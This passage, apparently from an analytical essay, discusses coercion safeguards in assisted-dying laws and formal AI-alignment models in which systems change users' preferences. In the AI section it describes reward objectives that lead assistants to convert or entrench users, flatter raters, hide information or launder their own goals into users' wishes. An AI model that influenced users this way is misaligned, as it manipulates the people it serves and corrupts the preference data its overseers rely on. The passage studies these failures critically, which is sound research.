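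*Requests for Medical Assistance in Dying by Young Dutch People* followed applications based on psychiatric suffering. Applicants withdrew in 188 (47.3 per cent) of the 397 closed cases, and 12 cases ended in an assisted death, after a median of 41 months. Seventeen applicants died by suicide before the process finished. Many of those who withdrew may have changed their minds, but some may have given up on the procedure.

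Patients in Oregon have further time to reconsider after they receive a prescription, because they decide when or whether to take the drugs. At least 100 of the people who received a prescription in 2025 died of other causes without taking them, though they had not necessarily changed their minds. Nugent writes that his wife, who was dying of cancer, prepared to end her life if she needed to. Her quality of life then improved greatly, and she died naturally. She apparently wanted to have the option, and that wish can be stable even in someone who never uses the option.

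### Safeguards that examine the surroundings

To find the son's influence on his father, a doctor has to look at more than what the father asks for and how often he asks. Assisted-dying laws contain several safeguards that provide for this wider examination.

Oregon requires two witnesses to attest that, as far as they know, the patient is acting voluntarily and nobody is coercing him to sign. One of them must not be a relative, an heir, or an owner or employee of the facility where the patient lives or receives treatment. The other can be, so a son could witness his father's request. A second doctor must examine the patient and verify that he is acting voluntarily. The law also forbids insurers to make a policy or its price depend on whether the patient makes a request, which removes one possible financial motive.

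Canada used to require two independent witnesses but now requires only one, who can be a health care provider. Practitioners interviewed for *Practitioners’ experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada’s medical assistance in dying law* unanimously welcomed this change because the old rule had delayed patients.

Some laws require a private conversation. California's End of Life Option Act requires the doctor to ask the patient, with nobody else present except an interpreter, whether anyone is pressuring him. Oregon's list of the prescribing doctor's duties includes no such interview. A private conversation can help a patient who knows he is under pressure and dares to say so. It will do less for a patient whose son has persuaded him, since he can sincerely answer that the decision is his own.

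A doctor can also ask who first raised the subject, since it may have been hospital staff rather than a relative. *Examining assisted suicide and euthanasia through the lens of healthcare quality* mentions a man with a neurological condition who had audio evidence that hospital staff offered him an assisted death when he had asked for care at home. New Zealand's End of Life Choice Act, as passed in 2019, addresses part of this risk by forbidding health practitioners to bring up assisted dying with a patient. But knowing who raised the subject rarely settles whether a wish is authentic, because a patient may welcome an option that a doctor mentions, and a son can hint until his father raises the subject himself.

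There is some evidence on whether doctors carry out and document these procedures. The same review reports that Colorado authorities had not received the second doctor's form for 42 of the 69 patients prescribed the drugs in 2017, though the consultations may still have taken place. It also cites a Belgian study in which doctors had formally reported only about half of assisted deaths. *Characteristics and outcomes of peer consultations for assisted dying request assessments* suggests that doctors may see cancer cases as less complex and so consult colleagues without special training in assisted dying. In Oregon in 2025, only two patients were referred for psychiatric or psychological evaluation. Patients there had typically known the prescribing doctor for four weeks, and a doctor who had known the father for that long would have little to compare his present wishes with.

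None of this shows how often coercion escapes notice. Oregon's annual summary covers people who received prescriptions, so it leaves out requests that doctors turned down because they suspected pressure, and nobody can count the cases doctors missed. In *Opening statement* (Jeanne, 2023), Oregon's deputy state health officer told Irish legislators that the data had not borne out concerns about patients being uneducated or short of money. That is useful evidence about who takes part, but relatives can also pressure educated and wealthy patients, whose heirs may have more to gain. The lack of documented cases therefore does not establish that hidden coercion is either rare or common.

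### Complaints about the wait from both sides

Most of the Canadian practitioners were glad to lose the ten-day wait, which one called "an artificial safeguard". They had often waived it because the patient was about to die or lose capacity. Some said that patients had thought about an assisted death at length before they made a written request, so the wait only prolonged their suffering. The ten days began only when the patient signed that request, and by then the patient may have held the wish for months. One participant would have kept the wait because it gave families time to take in the decision. Doctors who refuse to take part in assisted dying might also have judged the rule differently.

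Opponents of assisted dying worry that the official checks will pass people who are under pressure. In the last Lords debate on the English bill, Baroness Coffey said that checking for coercion had worried people most, including many who supported the principle (Clarke, 2026, *Assisted dying will not become law after time runs out*). Critics of repetition are right that a second request offers little protection against pressure, but they would be wrong to infer that most repeated requests come from it, since these figures provide no evidence of that.

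Both complaints can be correct, because they concern different patients. A 15-day wait takes up most of the time left to a woman who has three weeks to live and made up her mind last year, and it changes nothing for the man with the tired son. A longer wait would screen out more requests made in passing despair, but the woman would probably die before it ended, and the son would have more time to influence his father.

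## Formal criteria for AI systems that can change their users' preferences

A doctor who hears a patient's second request to die usually had little to do with the first, but an AI assistant that learns what its user wants by talking to her every day can change her preferences in those same conversations. The assistant's designers have to state its goal as a formula. If the formula rewards satisfied users, the assistant can score well by giving people what they want or by changing what they want. Several researchers have looked for formulas that rule out harmful influence of this kind.

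### A model in which the user can change

Engineers often describe a system that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the system, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. For an AI assistant, the reward function represents the user's preferences, and the standard model assumes that they never change.

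Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a user state, θ (theta), which covers everything in the user's mind that affects how she rates the system's actions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. Two versions of the same person may therefore rate the same step differently, and the model doesn't specify which version's rating counts. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could bring about.

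The user state θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate them. A change in θ might only mean that the user is tired.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for one step returns him to his natural state. In each state, Bob has a view about what the system should do.

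| | System does nothing | System exposes Bob to conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Rating by converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the designers tell the system to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings, where Bob rates each step by his preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over two steps, constant exposure totals 0 and inaction 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten steps they are 800 and 100. Converting Bob therefore gives the higher total over any period of three or more steps, though nobody designed the system to spread conspiracy theories.

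If an assessor asks converted Bob what he wants at the fifth step and again at the eighth, he will say both times that he wants more of the same. He also approves of what the system did to him. However, his preference is stable only because the exposure continues. If the assessor could switch the system off before asking again, Bob would revert to natural Bob after one step.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a setting with no randomness, in which a person has two possible states and a particular action moves her permanently from one to the other. They prove that if her average rating can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The system loses reward only while it is changing her, and the higher ratings then continue indefinitely. An influencer with this goal therefore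 benefits from making the change permanent.

The user may not welcome the influence either before or after it changes her. In another of their examples, she rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before the change, then 25 and 20 after it. The system still influences her because she rates everything higher once changed. Similarly, a company that judged its advisers by customer-satisfaction scores would reward them for making clients easier to please.

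Designers could try to prevent this by making the system plan only one step ahead, so that converting Bob would not be worthwhile. But short planning encourages other kinds of influence. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly to reduce such clickbait. However, longer planning might lead a system to encourage addictive habits.

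Real-time reward resembles the goal of recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time. Developers often train chatbots by asking people to read two answers and choose the one they prefer. This is closer to what Carroll and colleagues call final reward, which counts only the user's ratings at the end. A chatbot can raise such ratings by flattering the reader or hiding something from her. Both comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions about how developers train the systems.

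### Reward lock-in

One possible solution, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, is to record what Bob wants at the beginning and judge everything by that. If the designers record natural Bob's preferences, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. It would convert him again even if he returned to his natural state and no longer wanted them. They call this reward lock-in. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns that a man approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking and encourages them, even though he might otherwise have come to question them.

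Updating the record doesn't necessarily help. If the designers ask Bob again after his conversion, he will say he wants the conspiracy theories, and a system retrained on his answers will keep supplying them. The designers are then using a preference that earlier influence produced to decide what the system may do next.

Recording preferences through conversation also risks capturing temporary shifts in a user's values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking to a language model for no more than ten minutes shifted the value priorities people reported, though the shift had receded by the next task. A system that learned a user's values just after such a conversation could act on the shifted values for months.

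Giving the earlier self complete authority can also harm the later one. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though, once he is a poet, he rates every further step at −10. So a system that protects the original preference may still change the person.

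### Whose ratings should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows how a preference that the system itself has entrenched fares under the six that matter most for entrenchment.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Best policy for natural Bob | Does the entrenched preference pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | Convert him, given three steps | Yes |
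| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Convert him, even with one step | Yes |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing | Only if the original Bob favours the steps that produce it |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been at each step without the system | Do nothing | Only if those selves favour the steps that produce it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his state develops | Do nothing | No |
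| ParetoUD | Every self the system could bring about | Do nothing | Only if no such self prefers inaction |

Final reward, which judges an outcome by the preferences the person ends up with, is the easiest criterion for an influencer to satisfy. With a single step, the system gets +100 under Bob's new preferences if it converts him and +10 if it leaves him alone. The criterion is reasonable in that people often judge a decision better afterwards, but it gives no weight to the person before the change. Beth's implanted gratitude to the dean who had her brainwashed would therefore justify the brainwashing.

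The natural-shifts objective allows a person's preferences to change, because the system serves the preferences Bob would have developed on his own. It disregards those of converted Bob, who would not have existed without the system. But other people's influence is part of what happens without the system. If Ruth started using an assistant after the adviser's visits, the assistant would treat her wish for the flat as natural and might help to entrench it. Another weakness is that Derek would keep his ambition to write poetry if left alone, so this objective also pushes him into a life he will dislike.

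Constrained real-time reward is stricter and forbids any policy that influences the user. Carroll and colleagues say a policy influences the user if it changes the probability of any sequence of user states from what it would be if the system did nothing, whether or not anyone intended the change. This constraint excludes entrenchment by the system, but in most of their examples the only policy it permits is inaction. It would also exclude a tutor whose lessons made a child enjoy reading.

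ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", permits a policy that influences a person only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every self that the system could bring about in that person. Among the policies that qualify, the designers choose one that they could not improve for any self without making it worse for another. Over three steps, natural Bob rates constant exposure at −300 and inaction at +30, so constant exposure doesn't qualify. Converted Bob would rate inaction at −300, but inaction qualifies however he rates it.

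Unanimity therefore does protect the earlier self, but it may prevent the system from doing anything useful. It permits only inaction for Bob and Derek, and for many real systems every alternative would probably be one that some possible self objects to. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases people might ask whether to build the system at all.

Natural Bob also loses his veto if an earlier influencer converted Bob so thoroughly that nothing the system does could bring natural Bob back. The framework considers only selves that the system could bring about, so the only one left is the converted Bob, who approves of the exposure. A preference entrenched completely before the system arrived would therefore pass, whereas a partial conversion would leave a self who could object. Designers could extend the veto to selves the system can no longer bring about, but they would first have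 to decide which ones should have it.

A compromise would be to give each self some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change should choose using a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. If Bob's two selves had equal weight, exposure would score 0 per step and inaction −45, so the system would convert him. Natural Bob's values would need about 65 per cent of the weight for the system not to do so. This calculation assumes that 100 points from one self equal 100 from the other, which is disputed.

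Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula of this type will always give the right answer. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy. Her two selves give the same ratings as Bob's, so every rule based on the ratings must treat her as it treats him. Yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let the system convert Bob. A fuller model could record differences between the cases, such as the fact that the trainer does not deceive Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept this but think designers will rarely be able to include everything relevant.

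### Five constraints on the system's influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to add the kind of detail that the ratings leave out. Their model represents the user's beliefs separately from her preferences and divides the preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and commitments to lasting values. The system tries to improve the user's estimated well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. In the table, *t* counts the steps of the interaction, and the designers choose each limit.

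| Constraint | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ *D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε | Conflict *D* between layers of preference, given the situation *s* and added up over time, stays below a limit. The factor γ can give distant conflict less weight. |
| Reflective endorsement | *D*′(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε′ | The user's final self, θ_T, is not too dissatisfied with the whole course of events, τ. |
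| Bounded influence | Σ Δₜ ≤ *B*, and Δₜ ≤ δ at every step | The gap Δ between her average preferences with the system and under a baseline stays small. |
| Epistemic integrity | Expected error(*b*ₜ₊₁) ≤ error(*b*ₜ) | Factual errors in the beliefs *b* behind her preferences do not grow. |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | The less certain the system is of her preferences, the more it keeps her options open. |

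An influencer can satisfy inner coherence by persuading someone to give up one of two conflicting preferences. Suppose Ruth's love of her garden conflicts with her wish for company, producing 0.4 points of conflict per week with no discounting. If she thinks it over for ten weeks, the total is 4 points. If an assistant ends the conflict after two weeks by persuading her that she never cared much for gardening, the total is 0.8. With a limit of 1 point, the designers would have to reject the honest doubt and accept the persuasion. Kanwal and Tran say this limit applies to conflict that the system induces, but their formula adds up all conflict, including any the person already had. The formula therefore favours the tyrannical coherence that Gough describes in some patients with anorexia.

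Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. It can detect influence that people later regret, but it can't detect Bob's conversion, because Bob, once converted, would change nothing about it.

Epistemic integrity is harder to satisfy, at least when influence works through beliefs. Most of what Bob learns about conspiracies is presumably false. Unjustified certainty can also violate the constraint, as when the chatbot in the earlier example encouraged every plan and raised Ruth's confidence in moving from 60 to 97 per cent. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring errors in forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If 60 per cent is the right figure on the evidence, Ruth's expected score is 0.24 when she says 60 and 0.38 when she says 97. The chatbot violated the constraint by increasing her expected error,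 even though she wanted to move all along.

This requires someone to know that 60 per cent was the right figure. The constraint is also limited to factual errors. If the assistant strengthens Ruth's preference through habit, loyalty or a change in what she values, she may have no false belief to correct.

Empowerment most directly targets entrenchment. Kanwal and Tran want the system to avoid reducing a person's ability to change her mind while the system is unsure what she wants. But an entrenched user gives clear and consistent answers, so a system that learns from them will become more certain of her preferences, and the constraint will weaken. It therefore gives the least protection to people whom an influencer has already entrenched.

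Bounded influence is therefore the main safeguard when an entrenched preference involves no factual error. The budget *B* limits the total gap from the baseline, added up over time. A gap of 5 points that lasts 52 weeks uses up 260 points of the budget, whereas a gap of 50 points that vanishes after a week uses up only 50. *B* therefore mainly restricts lasting changes, while δ rules out large ones. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but in their formula it caps the distance from the baseline at any time, so an influencer can't get around it by moving slowly. If the designers reset the baseline each month to the user's current preference, however, the system could move her by the permitted amount every month.

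### Hardening a preference without moving it

The limit on influence compares averages, but an influencer can make a preference harder to change without changing its average. Suppose θ measures how strongly Ruth favours the flat, from 0 to 100, and she starts at 60. The table shows three invented cases in which an assistant keeps her at 60 for six months.

| Without the assistant | With the assistant | Gap between averages | Do the possible sequences of states differ? |
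|---|---|---|---|
| She ends at 40 or 80, equally likely | She stays at 60 | 0 | Yes |
| She cools on the move and ends at 30 | She stays at 60 | 30 | Yes |
| Nobody challenges her, and she stays at 60 | She stays at 60, with an answer to every objection | 0 | No |

In the first row, Ruth would have made up her mind one way or the other. The assistant prevented this, but her average is 60 in both cases, so Kanwal and Tran's formula detects no influence. The definition Carroll and colleagues use would detect some, because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences. A designer who wants to detect this kind of hardening should therefore look at how widely a user's preferences would have varied, as well as their average.

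The second row shows that hardening can appear even in the averages. Ruth's preference would have changed without the assistant, and the formula treats preventing a change the same as causing one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) warns that a personalised system may make people's current values so comfortable that they never consider alternatives. If a user would have outgrown those values without the system, the formula will show a gap from the baseline that widens over the years.

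Neither method detects the influence in the third row. The two Ruths give the same answers throughout the six months and would differ only if someone argued with them. If the solicitor raises her objections in the seventh month, one Ruth may drop to 35 while the other stays at 60. Designers would see this difference if the period they modelled included those objections, or if they made resistance to change part of θ. Kanwal and Tran's framework allows the second option because it leaves the contents of θ open. But a system that learns θ only from how people rate things now would assign both Ruths the same value.

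### Influence that people want

A rule that prevented all influence would also prevent much that people value. Students use a tutor partly to become interested in things, and patients see a therapist because they want to change. Kanwal and Tran call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable", and Gârbacea argues that designers have to decide how a system should influence people, since every system does. Even a system that gives everyone the same answers imposes the majority's tastes on the rest.

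Some researchers deliberately influence people's preferences to measure them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains systems on people's stated preferences, and it has to assume a mathematical model of how people form those preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to make people's preferences fit the assumed model more closely. This could make their answers more useful for training, but it could also make their preferences look more orderly to anyone who tests them against the same model.

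If some influence is welcome, doing nothing may be the wrong baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that designers of educational software might compare it with a human tutor. They also admit that no intervention is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, since intervention may restore their ability to choose. But allowing other baselines gives designers a lot of freedom. If a company took Ruth's adviser as the baseline for housing advice, a chatbot that entrenched her wish exactly as he did would be measured as having no influence on her.

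Gârbacea proposes that users should be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. She also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually instils its own objectives in users, who then express them as their own wishes. Correcting the profile would help users who notice this, but a user in converted Bob's position would see nothing to correct, because the profile would accurately describe his new preferences.

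Both formal proposals are modest. Carroll and colleagues assume that designers already know every possible user state and how each action changes it, and they use small invented examples to show that each objective can fail. Kanwal and Tran say that their five constraints are only one possible set, and they leave others to choose the measures of conflict and distance, the limits and the baseline. In practice, a system would have to infer preferences and beliefs that nobody can observe directly. It would also have to estimate what the user would have wanted without it, although nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system.

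Carroll and colleagues add that designers who cared only about their users' welfare would still face these problems, and that most companies also have to make money. A company that profits from converted users has a reason to choose generous limits and a favourable baseline.

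## Which redesigned consistency tests an influencer can still pass

A company that sets the limits on its own influence can make them easy to meet. Ruth's solicitor, by contrast, chooses the test herself, so she can try to make it hard for the adviser to pass. But the test has to be harder to pass with an induced preference than with an authentic one, because a test that is simply harder may also fail people whose preferences are their own.

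### Costs that fall on the right people

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) works out a condition of this kind for job applicants. In its model, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are and sets their pay by their education. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and education makes nobody more productive. Acquiring *y* units of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants get no education if 2 − *y*\* is below 1, and the more productive ones get *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\*/2 is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing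 from it.

The same reasoning applies to Ruth's solicitor. Suppose, using invented figures, the adviser earns £6,000 if Ruth buys the flat and each weekly visit costs him £100. If the solicitor only makes Ruth wait, the adviser can afford to keep visiting for up to 60 weeks. Now suppose Ruth's wish is her own, the move is worth £5,000 to her, and each week of delay costs her £150 in repairs and inconvenience. She will give up after about 33 weeks. A wait long enough to deter the adviser would therefore drive away clients with authentic wishes first.

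The solicitor could ask Ruth to spend the wait at her sister's, where the adviser cannot reach her. Suppose the adviser must make ten extra visits beforehand for each week her wish has to last without him. Those visits cost him £1,000 per week of absence, so he can afford six weeks, while Ruth can still bear a wait of 33 weeks.

| Test | Longest wait the influencer can afford | Longest wait Ruth will bear | Waits that separate them |
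|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth waits at home and the adviser keeps visiting | 60 weeks | 33 weeks | None |
| Ruth waits at her sister's | 6 weeks | 33 weeks | 7 to 33 weeks |
| The same, but the sale earns him £40,000 | 40 weeks | 33 weeks | None |
| The same as the second row, but software does his preparation for £100 per week of absence | 60 weeks | 33 weeks | None |

So a test can stop working because the influencer stands to gain more or because his methods have become cheaper.

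Spence points out that once a requirement separates the groups, raising it further only burdens the more productive applicants. Likewise, in the second row, a 30-week stay would be no better a test than a seven-week one and much worse for Ruth. He also shows that a difference in costs is necessary but not sufficient to separate the groups. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, no requirement would work, since one unit would not separate the groups and three would cost the productive applicants too much. The solicitor would have the same problem if Ruth's sister could take her only for a month or a year.

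A requirement can also last even though it distinguishes nobody. In another of Spence's examples, everyone acquires the education because the employer assumes that anyone without it is unproductive. Spence's employers later find out how productive their hires are and adjust their beliefs, but a solicitor seldom learns whether a client's wish was authentic, so she may never discover that her test is bad.

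### Questions nobody has rehearsed

The adviser prepared Ruth by guessing what a solicitor would ask. To make guessing harder, the solicitor could keep a bank of 100 objections and rewordings and draw five at random for each client. Suppose each one takes the adviser a visit to rehearse, and Ruth wavers on any she has not rehearsed. After 20 visits, he has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of having covered all five. After 80 visits, the chance is still only 32 per cent, and he has spent £8,000, which is more than the £6,000 he would earn.

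But the cost of changing what Ruth wants does not rise with the number of questions. Once she prefers the flat, she will choose it even under wordings that neither she nor the adviser has heard before. The students who put arbitrary prices on wine and keyboards gave sensible answers to each new question without any rehearsal. Hidden questions can expose a memorised answer, but they also give an influencer with enough money a reason to change the preference itself instead of coaching the answers.

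The questions won't stay hidden for long either. The adviser can ask Ruth afterwards what came up. A company whose customers each remember their five questions will have collected about 95 of the 100 after 60 customers. The solicitor would have to keep writing new questions, and a language model could probably prepare answers faster than she could write the questions.

The test will wrongly reject many people who have authentic preferences but mixed feelings, such as the man who cared about equality and resented people who refuse to work. It also disadvantages anyone who needs time to think. An unexpected rewording may change the answer of someone nobody has tried to influence, since equivalent wordings reversed the majority choice in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

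### Time away from the influencer

A preference that depends on regular contact should weaken when the contact stops, as Bob's taste for conspiracy theories did in the example by Carroll and colleagues. The solicitor could see whether Ruth's wish also weakens while she stays at her sister's.

The solicitor can also restore an option that Ruth believes she has lost. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's new preference is adaptive, meaning that he became indifferent to the grapes only because he could not have them. Elster asks why his indifference should then justify keeping them from him. If the new preference depends on the grapes being out of reach, the fox should want them again once he can reach them.

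Suppose the adviser convinced Ruth that nobody could make her house safe, and she has disliked it ever since. The solicitor then finds that Ruth can afford a stairlift. If Ruth now wants to stay, her dislike was probably an adaptation to a danger she wrongly thought she could not fix.

Enoch gives the reason that the solicitor has to ask a question before she mentions the stairlift. A fox who admits that the grapes are sweet, but eats something else because he is hungry, has taken the second-best option. His preferences have not adapted, and he will take the grapes if he can get them. Enoch also describes a teenager who wants to be a composer, finds that she lacks the talent and chooses philosophy over law. If she always ranked philosophy above law, that preference has not changed. Her preference for philosophy has adapted only if she now believes that she would choose it even if she could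 compose great music.

| What Ruth says before she hears of the stairlift | What she does when she hears of it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| She would stay if she could | Stays | The flat was her second choice |
| She would not stay even if she could | Stays | Her dislike of the house was adaptive |
| She would not stay even if she could | Moves | She has learned something, formed a habit or come under a lasting influence |

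Asking whether people are content can't replace asking the question in the first column, because people can be content with a condition they would prefer not to have. Enoch, citing the philosopher Peter Railton, says empirical research shows that people with a permanent colostomy bag can have greater well-being than they had expected, and greater than people whose bag is temporary, yet still prefer to live without it.

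The last row covers very different cases. Describing Elster's classification, Mongin (1991) explains that habit and learning both change preferences irreversibly and look alike to an observer. A farmer who returns to the country after working in the city may be attached to the life he is used to, or he may have compared the two and made an informed choice. If the adviser arranged a month's trial stay in the village and Ruth no longer wants her house afterwards, the solicitor faces the same uncertainty about whether she has grown used to the village or made an informed choice.

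Reversing a preference doesn't prove that it wasn't autonomous either. Elster tentatively suggested that an autonomous person's strict preferences should not reverse when her options change. Mongin objects that one of Elster's own examples breaks this rule. Elster thinks people's preferences became more autonomous during the Industrial Revolution, yet in his example they reverse their ranking of the old society and the new one. Their standards have risen because they now compare the industrial society they live in with a fairer one, so they think less of it.

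Announcing that an option has returned may change what people want. Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, asked people about tuition increases and decreases that were more or less likely to happen. When people felt highly involved, they judged both good and bad outcomes more desirable the more likely those outcomes seemed. If the solicitor tells Ruth that she can probably stay after all, Ruth may like the house more partly because staying now looks likely, which would replace one adaptation with another.

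Moving Ruth to her sister's creates a similar problem. Elster mentions a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London and in London when he is in Paris. Mongin notes that the man can always leave, so his options never change and his preference must depend on where he is. If Ruth stops wanting the flat while staying with her sister, she may have escaped the adviser's influence, or she may be responding to her sister's company and opinions.

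To pass this test, the adviser has to make the wish last without him. That may take a lot of effort if he relies on conversation, but he can also use other people and habits to sustain it. Once Ruth has told her family, given notice to her gardener and made friends in the village, they will remind her of the plan when he cannot. A chatbot on her phone could travel with her and keep reminding her too.

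Needing upkeep is also a poor sign that a preference belongs to someone else. A recovering alcoholic may stop wanting to stay sober if he stops going to his weekly meetings, and he may go because he knows this. If an assessor kept him from the meetings and he began to drink, she would be wrong to conclude that his wish for sobriety came from the group.

### Holding still and moving for good reasons

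None of the checks so far counts it in Ruth's favour when she changes her mind as she should. A two-sided test would require her preference to stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as whether the solicitor speaks of getting back 70 per cent or losing 30, and to weaken when she hears a relevant reason, such as a doubling of the service charge. Gough's requirement that a person be able to resist any given desire has a similar aim, but the two-sided test measures what Ruth does rather than what she is able to do.

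This changes the value of a pass considerably. Suppose that authentic preferences have a 0.8 probability of holding steady under irrelevant changes and a 0.7 probability of responding to a relevant reason, while for entrenched preferences the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.2. If the two results are independent, 56 per cent of authentic preferences and 19 per cent of entrenched ones pass both parts. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the chance that a preference is authentic to 75 per cent. Entrenched preferences usually fail because they are too fixed to respond to the relevant reason, though the same fixedness helped them pass the original checks.

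But someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. The news that the village pays the adviser could be relevant because it gives Ruth reason to doubt what he told her, though she might reply that she has checked the contract herself and his pay no longer matters. A solicitor who thinks nobody sensible would leave a garden may treat Ruth's indifference to losing hers as a symptom. Gough wants to keep such judgments out of capacity assessments, partly because the assessor is usually one overstretched person with few resources. He also thinks it plausible that assessors wrongly deny capacity to people from minority cultures because their values seem alien.

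Ruth could choose the reasons herself by writing down, before she sees the final contract, what would make her stay, for instance a service charge above £400 a month. The solicitor would then compare her behaviour with her own standard. But the adviser, who knows that the charge is £390, can help her write the list and suggest a limit that the charge won't exceed.

The adviser can also train the client to be open about things that do not affect his commission. He might encourage her to reconsider the floor, the parking space and the moving date, and praise her when she does. The solicitor would then see a thoughtful client who changes her mind for good reasons. If this training raises the chance that an entrenched preference appears responsive from 0.2 to 0.8, then 76 per cent of entrenched preferences pass, and a pass lowers the chance of authenticity to 42 per cent. The adviser gives up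 nothing he wants by training her this way. The solicitor can detect it only by testing the point on which he profits, so she needs to know what he gains.

The test also wrongly rejects some people with firm commitments. A vegan may have decided long ago that no ordinary argument will persuade him to eat meat, and a woman may keep a promise to her late husband even though circumstances have changed. Others cannot say why they like what they like, and the assessor's reasons will not affect them much.

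### Comparison with an earlier record or with other people

The adviser can influence what Ruth says she wants now, but not what she recorded before he arrived. Spence separates signals, which people can alter with effort or expense, from indices, which they cannot alter. His examples of indices include police and service records, since nobody can now change what happened. If Ruth wrote to her sister last winter that she hoped to die in her own house, the adviser cannot change what she wrote. He can only explain the letter away, forge another or make sure that nobody finds it.

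An AI system's designers could routinely save such records, but they would have to keep them out of the influencer's control, because a false record can shift people's later answers, as it did in Lund.

The simplest way to pass is to start influencing someone before anyone records their preferences. The village could begin sending Ruth cheerful magazines when she turns 60. An influencer can also look for people who already lean towards the choice he wants and make them surer, as the chatbot that encouraged every plan did, and the record will then show that they always wanted the flat. How hard the test is to pass depends on how early the records begin and how detailed they are. A letter saying that Ruth likes the village would not reveal her earlier doubts about it, but a record of what would have put her off might.

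Where there is no earlier record, a large organisation could compare people the influencer has reached with people he has not. Suppose a housing charity randomly chooses 200 of 400 older homeowners to use an advice chatbot, and 120 of those 200 later want to move, compared with 90 of the other 200. That difference of 15 percentage points is too large to attribute easily to chance. At least 30 of the 120 owe their wish to the chatbot, but the comparison cannot show which ones. The influencer could also hide his effect by advertising to everyone, which would leave nobody to compare them with. And if he only makes people's existing wishes firmer, the same share of each group may want to move.

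A record of someone's preferences can show that they have changed their mind, but not which preference deserves respect. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Their ParetoUD rule gives every earlier self a veto, which protects people from bad influence but also blocks changes they would come to welcome. An assessor who treats the earlier preference as the authentic one will wrongly reject the new preferences of people who have learned something, recovered from an illness or grown older.

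### How the influencer worked and what he gained

The solicitor could look into the adviser's visits instead of testing Ruth's answers. That would no longer be a consistency test, because the conclusion would depend on what someone did to produce the preference.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox, for example, could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he saw that he believed it only because he could not reach them. Someone with such a preference has not decided on it for himself.

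Colburn uses this to separate adaptation from what Elster calls character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wishes to fit them. For example, a widow who can no longer manage her stairs might set out to become fond of a flat. Her wishes, like the fox's, change because her options have changed, so an assessor who only compared current wishes with an earlier record might reject hers as well as the fox's. Colburn thinks character planning can support a person's autonomy because nothing about it is hidden from her.

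Elster suggested some outward signs that might distinguish the fox from the planner. The fox lowers his opinion of what he cannot have, and tends to lower it further than his situation requires, whereas the planner raises her opinion of what she can have. Mongin points out that Elster did not test this, and that many cases are mixed. A soldier may ask to go to the front to become braver, and may also grow more indifferent to danger than he intended. An adviser who had read Elster could also teach Ruth to speak fondly of the house she was leaving, so that she would not show the fox's signs.

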